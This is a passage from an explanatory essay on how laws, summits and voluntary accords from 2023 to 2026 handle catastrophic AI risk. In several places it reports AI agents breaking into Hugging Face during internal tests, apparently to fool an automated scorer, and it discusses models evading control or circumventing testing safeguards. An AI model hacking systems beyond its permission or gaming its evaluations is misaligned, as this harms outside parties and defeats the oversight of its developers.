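The American threshold is about 300 times higher. The Congressional Research Service described DeepSeek's R1 as advanced, but training the model it was built on took about a thirtieth of the computation in the American threshold. That model used 37 billion parameters at a time and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which implies about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

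Better training methods make any fixed computing threshold less useful. Dario Amodei told senators in 2023 that training efficiency was doubling every year. At that rate, a model that needed 10²⁶ calculations to train in 2023 would need about 1.25 × 10²⁵ in 2026, and its developer would have no duties to the government. The thresholds also don't count the computing power a model uses when it answers.

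The main argument for the threshold is that before training starts, a company already knows roughly how much computing power it will use, but nobody can test the model yet. Training on an unprecedented scale is also more likely to produce new abilities. The 2023 model that became eight times cheaper by 2026 would be familiar by then, but it could still be dangerous in the hands of people who couldn't afford it before.

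This argument supports using compute to decide which models to examine, but not to decide which are safe. Legislators can add other triggers. Biden's lower threshold for biological models was a sensible way to cover small, specialised models that may be more dangerous than a large chatbot.

### Europe's presumption

The EU's AI Act sets a lower threshold, 10²⁵ floating-point operations used in training, and makes misclassifications easier to correct. It presumes that a general-purpose model above the threshold poses "systemic risk" and requires the developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks. The developer can argue that the model doesn't pose such a risk, and the Commission can add a model below the threshold that does.

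The Act defines systemic risk broadly. The risk must come from the abilities of the most capable models, be able to spread widely, and have a significant effect on the EU market. That effect can come from the model's reach, or from actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, so both discrimination and a pandemic can count. This breadth meant lawmakers didn't have to choose between present and future harms, but a developer can't easily tell when it has assessed enough.

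A code of practice from July 2025 is more specific. Companies that choose to follow it must always assess four risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All four resemble fears that senators discussed in 2023.

Developers of systemic-risk models must test them, reduce the risks they find, secure the models and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, and a year later the Commission gained the power to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

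### How California's bill lost its strictest duties

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024. The bill would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations and $100 million to train, and it was meant to prevent "critical harm". It defined this as mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or from crimes a model committed with little human oversight; or other harms of similar severity.

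Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, had already weakened it that month. Developers would have to take "reasonable care" instead of giving "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe. Wiener also dropped a proposed new agency and limited the attorney general's power to seek penalties before any harm occurred. Anthropic had asked for a similar change, arguing that the state should focus on deterring companies from causing a catastrophe.

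Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He wrote that regulating only the largest models could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller ones might be equally dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting and would apply strict standards even to basic functions. *An Examination of California and New York Policy on Regulating Frontier AI* (2025), from the technology trade association CCIA, summarizes his concerns as the bill's breadth and a poor match between its rules and the risks.

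When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he wrote that California couldn't wait for a major catastrophe before acting, but he also demanded empirical evidence. He commissioned the expert report that recommended "trust but verify". According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), Wiener's next bill, SB 53, was an attempt to carry out that report's recommendations and was "much narrower" than SB 1047. Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

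| | SB 1047, vetoed | SB 53, in force |
|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Those with a model above 10²⁶ calculations and $100 million in training costs | Those with a model above 10²⁶ calculations, but most duties apply only if annual revenue exceeds $500 million |
| Harm to prevent | Mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident |
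| Duty of care | Reasonable care to avoid an unreasonable risk of critical harm | None. The developer publishes a safety framework and must follow it |
| Release of a dangerous model | Forbidden if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No ban |
| Shutdown | The developer must be able to shut the model down fully before training begins | No such duty |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | No such duty |
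| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, then 30% for later violations | $1 million per violation |

For a model that used $1 billion of computing power, the maximum penalty for a first violation fell from $100 million under SB 1047 to $1 million under SB 53. However, SB 1047's large penalties generally required actual harm or an imminent threat to public safety, while a company can be fined under SB 53 just for failing to publish a document.

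Critics of speculation removed duties that required someone to judge a future risk, but they did not remove the speculative harms. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk covers expert-level help with biological and similar weapons, cyberattacks and serious crimes committed without meaningful human oversight, and a model "evading the control" of its developer or user. SB 1047 had no separate clause for evading control. A model doesn't have to be conscious to evade control, although *The New Republic's Risk Assessment* mocks the concern as a fear that a model will become "semi-sentient".

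Newsom's complaint about model size had little effect on the text of SB 53 either. The bill keeps the same compute threshold and applies most duties only to companies with large revenues, so it could fail to cover a small, dangerous model just as easily. He signed it anyway, which suggests that he cared more about how heavy the duties were than about which companies they applied to.

According to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*, much of SB 53 codifies practices that large developers already claim to follow, and doing so puts competitors on an equal footing. The law also makes those promises harder to break, because the state can penalise a company that ignores its own framework. A company that wants fewer duties can still write a weaker framework, but must publish that framework.

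### The incident that California's definition misses

SB 53 was already in force when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, but its plain wording probably didn't require OpenAI to report the attack to California as a "critical safety incident". The law counts loss of control or unauthorised access to a model's parameters only if it causes death or bodily injury.

One clause applies, even without an injury, when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. OpenAI could have argued that its agents were trying to fool an automated scorer, and that cheating on a test didn't make a disaster more likely. California could have replied that the scorer was one of OpenAI's controls.

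Another duty looks more useful here because it covers models that developers use internally, such as the unreleased one behind most of the attack. Large developers must give the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from these models. But the summaries cover only what a company expects, so they can't alert the state to a message board that the company hasn't understood.

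The injury requirement spares companies from reporting every strange result and officials from reading them all. But it also undermines the main purpose of reporting, which is to learn from failures before anyone gets hurt.

### New York and Illinois follow

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act went through a similar change in a few months. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have barred companies from releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of contributing to at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). It set maximum penalties of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

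Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to replace most of its text with language close to California's. The new text dropped the ban on releases and lowered the penalties to $1 million and $3 million. New York kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and added an office to oversee developers. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Phillips-Robins and Singer (2026), in *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California on Frontier AI*, thought the two states' "overwhelming convergence" mattered more than their remaining differences.

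Illinois restored one of the duties that California had dropped. SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, requires large developers to have an independent third party audit their safety practices. Dunne (2026) called this a first in the United States and thought the three state laws looked deliberately coordinated. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

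### Should Washington override the states?

In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year freeze on state AI laws from a budget bill. Supporters of the freeze then tried to block such laws through the annual defence bill, but Republicans dropped the provision, according to *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state law, however, and California's law took effect three weeks later.

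Supporters of overriding state laws say that companies can't follow fifty different sets of rules. For frontier models, this was still mostly a forecast in 2026, since only three states had laws covering them and those laws shared most of their definitions. A company could satisfy all three deadlines for incident reports by meeting the shortest. The argument would become stronger if other states adopted incompatible tests or bans.

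Opponents of a federal override worry that Congress will remove state duties and put little in their place. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, opposes an override if the federal standard is too weak, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). Even a strong federal law could become outdated, and states could not then fix it. Recent history supports the opponents' concern, because every American law in force on catastrophic AI risk came from a state.

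### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed federal proposal began as a discussion draft in June 2026 from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. For three years, it would have overridden state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. LawAI called the draft the best attempt so far but said it shouldn't pass in that form, and asked for a narrower override and stronger federal powers.

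Obernolte and Trahan introduced a revised bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes three levels of duty, with revenue and spending measured over the previous three years.

| Developers | Main duties |
|---|---|
| Any with a model above 10²⁶ calculations | Publish a report on each new model and report critical safety incidents |
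| Those with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending | Also register, publish and follow a safety framework, pay for a yearly audit, and report catastrophic risks from their models |
| Those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending | Also hire a licensed organisation to assess continuously whether their precautions are good enough |

Penalties for breaking these rules would reach $1 million per violation per day. Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican who co-sponsored the bill, defended the spending tests as a way to cover a "handful of companies" without burdening start-ups, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). But spending measures danger no better than compute does. The bill would not require a safety framework or an audit from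 a company that spent $900 million on one dangerous model.

The July bill's definition of catastrophic risk closely follows California's, with the same thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion in damage. It requires a "foreseeable and material risk" that the model will materially contribute to the harm. A cyberattack that cost 1,000 companies $900,000 each would not meet the damage threshold, because the total is $900 million. Unlike the June draft, the July bill requires all the damage to come from a single incident.

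The U.S. House bill *FRONTIER Act* (2026) allows officials to raise the compute threshold but not lower it. They must consider improvements in training efficiency, which are a reason to lower the threshold if the aim is to keep covering equally capable models. The sponsors may have wanted to avoid regulating ordinary models once 10²⁶ calculations become cheap. That is reasonable, but if a small model proved dangerous, officials would need a new law to cover it through the compute threshold.

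The bill would treat loss of control as a reportable incident even if nobody was hurt, so in this respect it would cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face better than California's law does. But loss of control is not among the 22 terms the bill defines. OpenAI, which stopped its agents once it noticed them, could therefore argue that it had failed to pay attention but had never lost control.

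### Who decides whether a risk is acceptable?

The FRONTIER Act would have the licensed organisations judge whether a developer's precautions are adequate. Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, prefers this to putting technical standards into law, because the organisations can change their methods as models change. The organisations would need to be independent of the AI industry, and could lose their licences if they approved precautions that later proved inadequate. But developers would still choose and hire them.

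Precautions would be adequate if a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk, taking account of the probability and size of both. Suppose a model would bring $50 billion in benefits and might cause a $1 trillion disaster. The two are equal when the chance of disaster is:

$50 billion ÷ $1,000 billion = 5%

The model would pass at any chance of catastrophe below 5%, or below 10% if its benefits doubled. The test allows more danger from more useful models, even though the people who benefit may not be the people harmed. It also requires an estimate of the probability of catastrophe, and Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor consider such estimates groundless.

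If a licensed organisation found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to tell the commerce secretary, who could restrict or suspend the model. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90. Renewal would require a new finding. The company could demand a hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day per violation.

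These limits protect companies from a minister who acts on a rumour. They also mean that an alarming incident isn't enough by itself. The Hugging Face attack injured nobody and apparently caused far less than $1 billion in damage, so the secretary would have had to show that something much worse was about to happen.

In October 2026, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web, the draft would have made government intervention harder. Evaluators would not have needed licences, and the government could have blocked a model only by proving an imminent catastrophic risk to a court. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. It would also have overridden some state laws, but Anthropic admitted that the wording of this provision was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

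Companies have more protection from political pressure if a court must give its approval first. But a judge might have only days to assess a forecast about a model that the company understands far better than the government does.

### Compulsory tests and a duty of care

Hawley and Blumenthal's Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, introduced in September 2025, would require developers above a compute threshold to submit their models to an Energy Department programme for testing before putting them on the market, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The programme would examine the risk of loss of control and of serious damage to jobs, economic competition and civil liberties. LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* reports that the programme would last up to seven years unless Congress renewed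 it, and that a plan for permanent oversight would be due within 360 days.

This is a sensible way to write a law about an uncertain danger, because the tests would provide evidence for later rules and the programme would end if Congress didn't renew it. But the tests would take place before release, and OpenAI's agents did their damage even earlier, during the company's own tests. A government laboratory can also make the same mistakes as a company, as the UK AI Security Institute did in its test of Claude Mythos 5.

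In September 2026, Republican majority leader John Thune, Ted Cruz of Texas and Minnesota Democrat Amy Klobuchar considered a different approach in the Senate, a "duty of care" that would require companies to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. Rozen (2026) reported in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* that the government could block unsafe models and companies could challenge those decisions in federal court. The proposal would also have stopped states from enforcing their own laws on some of those risks.

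Three days later, *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (Rozen, 2026) described a version under which the commerce secretary could demand proof that a company was taking reasonable steps and send government auditors to test its products. It wasn't clear what would count as reasonable. Courts usually decide this by looking at past accidents and what careful competitors do, but AI has few accidents to learn from, and all the competitors may be taking the same risk.

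A duty of care spares Congress from having to predict which precautions will work. The duty can also adapt. Monitoring agents during tests, for example, seemed excessive in 2025 but looks reasonable after July 2026. Companies can fairly object that they would learn the standard only after breaking it. Published safety frameworks could help by letting a court compare companies' precautions.

Liability requires even less forecasting, because a company pays damages only if harm occurs. People who think a catastrophe will never happen should expect liability for it to cost companies little beyond insurance and legal advice. A House Democrat has proposed making it easier for victims to sue AI developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

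But liability is a weak deterrent against the largest disasters. A company worth $10 billion that caused $1 trillion in damage could pay for at most 1% of it, so its owners would have too little reason to prevent the rest. Compulsory insurance would help only up to the amount insurers were willing to cover. Liability therefore suits data theft and other limited harms better than the hypothetical pandemics that prompted much of the legislation.

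### Banning what does not yet exist

Senator Bernie Sanders's bill of 23 September 2026 relies most heavily on a forecast. It would permanently ban artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and create a Cabinet-level department to police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*).

Enforcing a ban on superintelligence requires a way to identify it before someone finishes building it, because a test of the completed system could come too late. A limit on computing power could stop companies earlier, but it would also block many systems that would never have become superintelligent, and it might miss a superintelligent system that needed less computing power. Supporters of a ban can reply that if superintelligence could kill everyone, a law that stops too much research is better than one that stops too little. This argument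 is persuasive only to someone who already thinks the danger is serious. House Speaker Mike Johnson rejected any moratorium because he feared that the United States would lose its lead over China.

A more modest bill from Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, would require powerful models to have a "kill switch" and would let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns. An inspector could already check whether a company can turn its model off, but a switch is of limited use without monitoring, as OpenAI found in July.

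### From forecasts to incidents

The Hawley–Blumenthal bill was almost a year old when the senators demanded a vote on it in September 2026. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that their letter argued that rogue agents breaking into websites and systems had "removed lingering doubts" about the damage such agents could do to the country's cyber infrastructure. The senators were citing incidents that happened after they wrote the bill. Similarly, the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act published the June draft almost seven weeks before OpenAI disclosed the attack.

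| Proposal | What its case rests on | Position by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Hawley–Blumenthal testing bill | Forecasts when introduced, then agents' break-ins | Not passed |
| FRONTIER Act | Mainly forecasts of catastrophe. A co-sponsor also cited the OpenAI incident | Not passed |
| Senate duty of care | Forecasts of catastrophe, amid concern about recent break-ins | Talks stalled in late September |
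| Sanders ban | A forecast of superintelligence | Not passed |
| Anthropic draft | A forecast that the government would have to prove in court | Anthropic promised changes |
| SAFE AI Act | Recent break-ins and experts' warnings | Outline published on 19 November |

The incidents are good reasons to require monitoring, secure testing and reports of near misses, because those measures address what went wrong. They don't show that a model is close to killing 50 people, the kind of harm that would justify an emergency order under the FRONTIER Act. A legislator who cites the Hugging Face attack to support such orders still needs to argue that more serious incidents are coming.

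The SAFE AI Act would instead let states adopt stricter rules than its own. Its sponsors, Democrats Sara Jacobs of California and Don Beyer of Virginia and Republican Celeste Maloy of Utah, want compulsory safety frameworks, incident reports, civil penalties and emergency powers over dangerous models. Jacobs calls the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling", according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

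Even a bill with support from both parties would probably need Trump's signature. In September he called warnings of an AI takeover a "hoax" and said that a strong and smart president was the only guardrail AI needed. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported on 29 September that senators might not introduce a joint bill before the election. The voluntary accord that Trump signed with AI companies the same day created no legal duties.

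## What public bodies and international agreements did these fears lead to?

Between 2023 and 2026, governments that worried about advanced AI mostly held summits, created institutes to test models, and asked companies for promises. The British and American institutes depended on developers' cooperation and couldn't block a release.

### The agencies that nobody built

In May 2023, Sam Altman proposed to senators an agency that would license AI development above a certain level of capability and could revoke the licence of any company that broke its safety rules. Some senators distrusted agencies more than they distrusted AI regulation. Josh Hawley said that regulators usually end up captured by the businesses they oversee, and asked why Congress shouldn't just let people sue. Richard Blumenthal was more favourable, but warned that companies would easily outmanoeuvre a regulator that lacked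 money and scientists.

Congress has to pass a law to create such an agency and then keep funding it, so opponents get several chances to stop it. President Joe Biden's reporting order of October 2023 needed only his signature, which is also why Donald Trump could revoke it on his first day back in office.

In May 2023, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI proposed an international agency to oversee advanced AI in a post titled *Governance of superintelligence*. They modelled it on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries don't divert nuclear material into weapons. The new agency would inspect any project above a set level of capability or computing power, require audits, and restrict how developers used the results. It would concentrate on existential risk and leave other questions, such as what a chatbot may say, to individual countries.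 In June, UN secretary-general António Guterres said he favoured the idea but that only member states could create such an agency.

These fears have not led to an international AI inspectorate, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) offers only limited encouragement as a precedent. It opened in 1957, 12 years after the first atomic bombs, and it doesn't inspect the nuclear arsenals of the United States or China. Those two countries also lead in AI, so an AI inspectorate would have to begin with them. AI models are also harder to track than plutonium, because anyone who has the file can copy it. Inspectors could probably detect a very large training run from its chips and electricity use, but they would have much more trouble finding out where the finished model went.

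In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a panel of 40 experts to summarise research on AI and a regular meeting for governments to discuss the technology, but neither can inspect AI laboratories. The Council of Europe produced a binding treaty on AI in 2024, which mainly protects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Negotiators began work on the treaty before ChatGPT appeared, so fears of catastrophe had little influence on it.

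### What the Bletchley summit produced

Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, held the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed a declaration there. They wrote that the most capable models had the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or unintentional, and named cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation as particular concerns. They also mentioned control problems, in which a model doesn't do what people intend.

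The declaration committed its signatories to study these risks together and meet again, but it imposed no requirements on companies. A smaller group of governments and companies agreed at the summit that governments should help test new models before release, but China did not join.

| Body | Job | Power over companies | Forecast risks in its founding documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Safety Institute, November 2023 | Test advanced models, do safety research and share findings | None. It was explicitly not a regulator | Misuse in biology and hacking, harm to society, loss of control |
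| US AI Safety Institute, November 2023 | Write testing guidelines and evaluate models, as part of the federal standards agency NIST | None | Dangerous capabilities, alongside algorithmic discrimination and fake content |
| *International AI Safety Report*, commissioned at Bletchley | Summarise the research for governments | None | Malicious use, malfunctions including loss of control, and wider effects such as lost jobs |

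According to its founding paper, the British institute's mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. This is an unusual purpose for a public body, and a sensible one if the main problem is that nobody knows what the next model will do. But the institute could do this only for models that companies chose to let it examine. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements giving the American institute access to new models before and after release. Later that year the two institutes jointly tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

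The British institute provided the secretariat for the *International AI Safety Report*, but Yoshua Bengio and the other writers had the final say over its content. Governments have more control over the UN's climate reports, whose summaries they approve line by line. That process is slow, but governments then find it awkward to disown the result. The AI report's writers could publish faster, but no government had to accept what they wrote.

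### Promises from the companies

In July 2023, before either institute existed, Biden obtained voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. According to the White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023), they agreed to have people inside and outside the companies test their models for weaknesses, including potential misuse in biology and hacking. They also agreed to look for bias and for signs that a model could copy itself.

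The promises about particular models covered only those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", which then meant more powerful than GPT-4 or Claude 2. A company could therefore release another model as dangerous as GPT-4 without breaking these promises. Fortune (2023) reported that the companies hadn't settled who would audit them or hold them accountable.

Sixteen companies, including the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, went further at the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024. They promised to decide in advance what level of risk would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risk below that level. But each company chose its own level and judged for itself whether its models had reached it.

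The companies intended the 2023 American commitments to last until rules covering substantially the same issues came into force. Congress had passed no such rules by September 2026, so under their own terms the commitments were still in effect when four of the same seven companies signed a new set.

### "Safety" goes out of fashion

The third summit, which its French hosts called the AI Action Summit, took place in Paris in February 2025, three weeks after Trump returned to office. JD Vance, the American vice-president, told the audience that he had come to talk about AI opportunity and that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". He also suggested that when a large, established company asks for safety rules, governments should check whether the rules would benefit the public or the company.

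About 60 countries signed the summit's statement, which emphasised open and inclusive AI, jobs and the environment. The United States and Britain did not sign. A British spokesperson complained that the statement offered too little practical clarity on global governance and didn't adequately address national security. The second complaint concerned the kind of danger that the Bletchley summit had focused on.

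Three days after Vance's speech, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It would focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and not on bias or freedom of speech. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said the institute's work wouldn't change.

In June 2025 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the American institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He complained that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. The department told the center to focus its evaluations on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", to assess foreign models, and to protect American companies from burdensome foreign rules.

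| Risk | Britain after February 2025 | United States after June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks | Kept | Kept |
| Loss of control | Absent from the headline list, but the institute went on researching it | Not named in the new mission |
| Bias and discrimination | Dropped | Dropped |
| Fraud and child sexual abuse | More prominent | Not named |
| Hidden flaws and influence in foreign models | Not named | Added |

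The Commerce Department called biological risk "demonstrable," but in 2025 nobody had demonstrated an AI-assisted biological attack. What testers can demonstrate is that a model is able to answer difficult questions about pathogens. The department kept a forecast about weapons and described it as an established fact, but it left out loss of control, for which the evidence at the time also came mostly from tests.

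The British and American governments dropped discrimination, a documented harm, from their AI safety work but kept mass-casualty weapons, a mostly predicted one. Kamala Harris's attempt to make "AI safety" cover both had lasted 15 months in Britain and 19 in the United States. Critics who say that distant dangers draw attention away from present ones could cite this as evidence, but fear of extinction doesn't explain it well. The officials responsible talked about national security, growth and censorship, and Britain put more emphasis on fraud and child abuse, which are also present harms.

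The next summit, held in New Delhi in February 2026, was called the AI Impact Summit. By then neither government's institute had "safety" in its name, and Bengio's report was the main remaining initiative from Bletchley that did.

### A hoax and an accord

On 14 September 2026, while Congress was still reacting to Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, Trump called himself "the Hoax Buster" on Truth Social. He mocked the idea that AI would "take over, consume, and destroy the World" and compared it to warnings about climate change, according to RTL Today's *'I am the hoax buster'* (2026). ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026) reported his claims that any effort to limit the technology was part of a "SICK conspiracy" and that he was a sufficient guardrail himself. In *I am the Hoax Buster*, Basu (2026) thought Trump had made the argument over AI safety starkly personal.

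Other leaders went in the opposite direction a week later. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) opens with the technology's benefits and then turns to recent cases of AI systems "circumventing testing safeguards" and exploiting vulnerabilities. According to Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026), the signatories included leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission. They wanted compulsory testing of frontier models and raised the possibility of an international oversight body. Guterres had supported that idea in 2023, and it now had governments behind it, though they hadn't agreed to create anything.

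Then, on 29 September, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI. (That day he also ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", as The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced.) Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of checks that companies should set up:

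- controls that monitor what a model can do, and whether it behaves as intended, during training and use
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find
- an outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls independently
- an independent committee of the company's board that receives reports from all of them

The signatories named cyber, biological and chemical threats, and said that companies should ensure their models don't hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways. Mascellino linked this last clause to a series of disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Trump signed the accord, including that clause, 15 days after calling the fear of an AI takeover a hoax. He can hold both positions, since an agent that cheats on a test is very different from robots invading cities. But the accord is hard to reconcile with the claim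 that any effort to limit the technology is a conspiracy.

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. According to its text, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reported that Dario Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks credited the president with getting companies to accept responsibility for safety.

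Amazon and Microsoft, which had made the 2023 promises, were not among the six signatories. Nvidia mainly sells chips to companies that train models, and Huang's signature does not bind those customers.

### Five deadlines and no finished audit

In early October Trump created a task force to deal with AI companies, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, reported that it would include Vance and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Clayton's appointment put AI safety under an intelligence chief rather than a standards agency or a regulator.

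The September accord set no deadlines. On 3 December the task force met the signatories, with SpaceX now listed in place of xAI, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The White House then published deadlines, which Stan (2026) sets out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

| What each company promised | Deadline |
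|---|---|
| A team of its own staff to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| An agreement with an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| A public plan, with dates, for technical safeguards | 31 December 2026 |
| The company's own minimum standards for those safeguards | 31 January 2027 |
| A compliance review by independent board members, as a goal only | 31 January 2027 |

The public can easily check whether a company has hired an auditor, which makes these promises more useful than most of the results of the Bletchley summit. But a company could meet every deadline without anyone completing an audit because, as Stan points out, there is no deadline for finishing one. The last item only requires companies to aim for a meeting. The companies also write the minimum standards themselves, so they could set standards that are easy to pass.

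The lack of rules for auditors is a bigger weakness. A commentary by a professional auditor, Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), argues that the accord needs such rules, partly to protect auditors who do the work properly from competitors who don't. The writer has a commercial interest in this market, but the argument holds anyway. Suppose a competent auditor has a 30% chance of missing a serious flaw. A company that quietly tries three auditors, and publishes only the most favourable result, has about a 66% chance of getting a clean report if their mistakes are independent:

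1 − 0.7³ = 0.657

Requiring companies to disclose every auditor they engage would remove this advantage. The accord could also fail even if everyone were honest because, unlike financial auditors, auditors of frontier models have no agreed standard for when a model is safe enough.

A voluntary agreement can't bind a company that doesn't sign it. If the six signatories spend money and time on safety and a competitor doesn't, they are at a disadvantage and come under growing pressure to do less. A law can remove that disadvantage within one country, but not when a foreign company offers its model for download. This is the best practical argument for agreements between governments.

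### Outside evaluators inside the laboratories

Anthropic and OpenAI gave some outsiders access before the December deadlines. On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that six staff from the testing organisation METR would have access similar to that of its employees. It compared them to the government examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and a more limited right to publish.

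OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire would each work inside the company within an agreed scope and publish their own findings. OpenAI could remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

This is a large improvement on testing a finished model from outside. METR's investigators had only six days at OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack. Evaluators who stay for months have time to learn which records exist and whom to ask, and they could notice a problem before it becomes an incident.

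The comparison with bank examiners makes the arrangement sound stronger than it is. A bank can't send its examiners home, and their regulator can order it to change its practices. METR's staff are at Anthropic by invitation, and their strongest option is to publish. An agreed scope can also leave out the most important question, as METR's did when it excluded OpenAI's safeguards from the July investigation. Still, withdrawing access from an evaluator with a public reputation can hurt a company, since outsiders would ask what it was hiding.

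### A second Paris text and the Manchester Compact

Diplomats also returned to the word "safety", which Vance had mocked. The February 2025 Paris statement had treated safety as one item among many. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), dated 10 November, begins with the benefits of AI and the aim of making it widely available. Its signatories then state that frontier models cross national borders, and that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone.

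Andy Burnham, Britain's prime minister, made a more ambitious proposal on 30 November, calling on countries to agree that people must always keep control of AI. He warned that AI might be close to a tipping point at which it would improve itself without human direction. Burnham wants to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, to negotiate a "Manchester Compact". According to the Prime Minister's Office, the compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and uses of AI that benefit people. Burnham will also chair a new Cabinet committee on AI.

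The G20 has an advantage over a coalition of willing countries because both the United States and China belong to it. But it can't enforce what its members agree, and because it works by consensus, either country could easily weaken the text. An agreement to disclose incidents looks like the most achievable part, since several governments already collect this information and each would gain from learning about another country's near miss. A promise to keep people in control is easier to sign but hard to check, because nobody has defined how much independence an AI system may have before people have lost control of it.

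Burnham indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law, Business Quarter reported. Ministers had promised such a law two years earlier. If the G20 talks fail, Britain could be left without either the principles or the law.

### How much did speculation cause?

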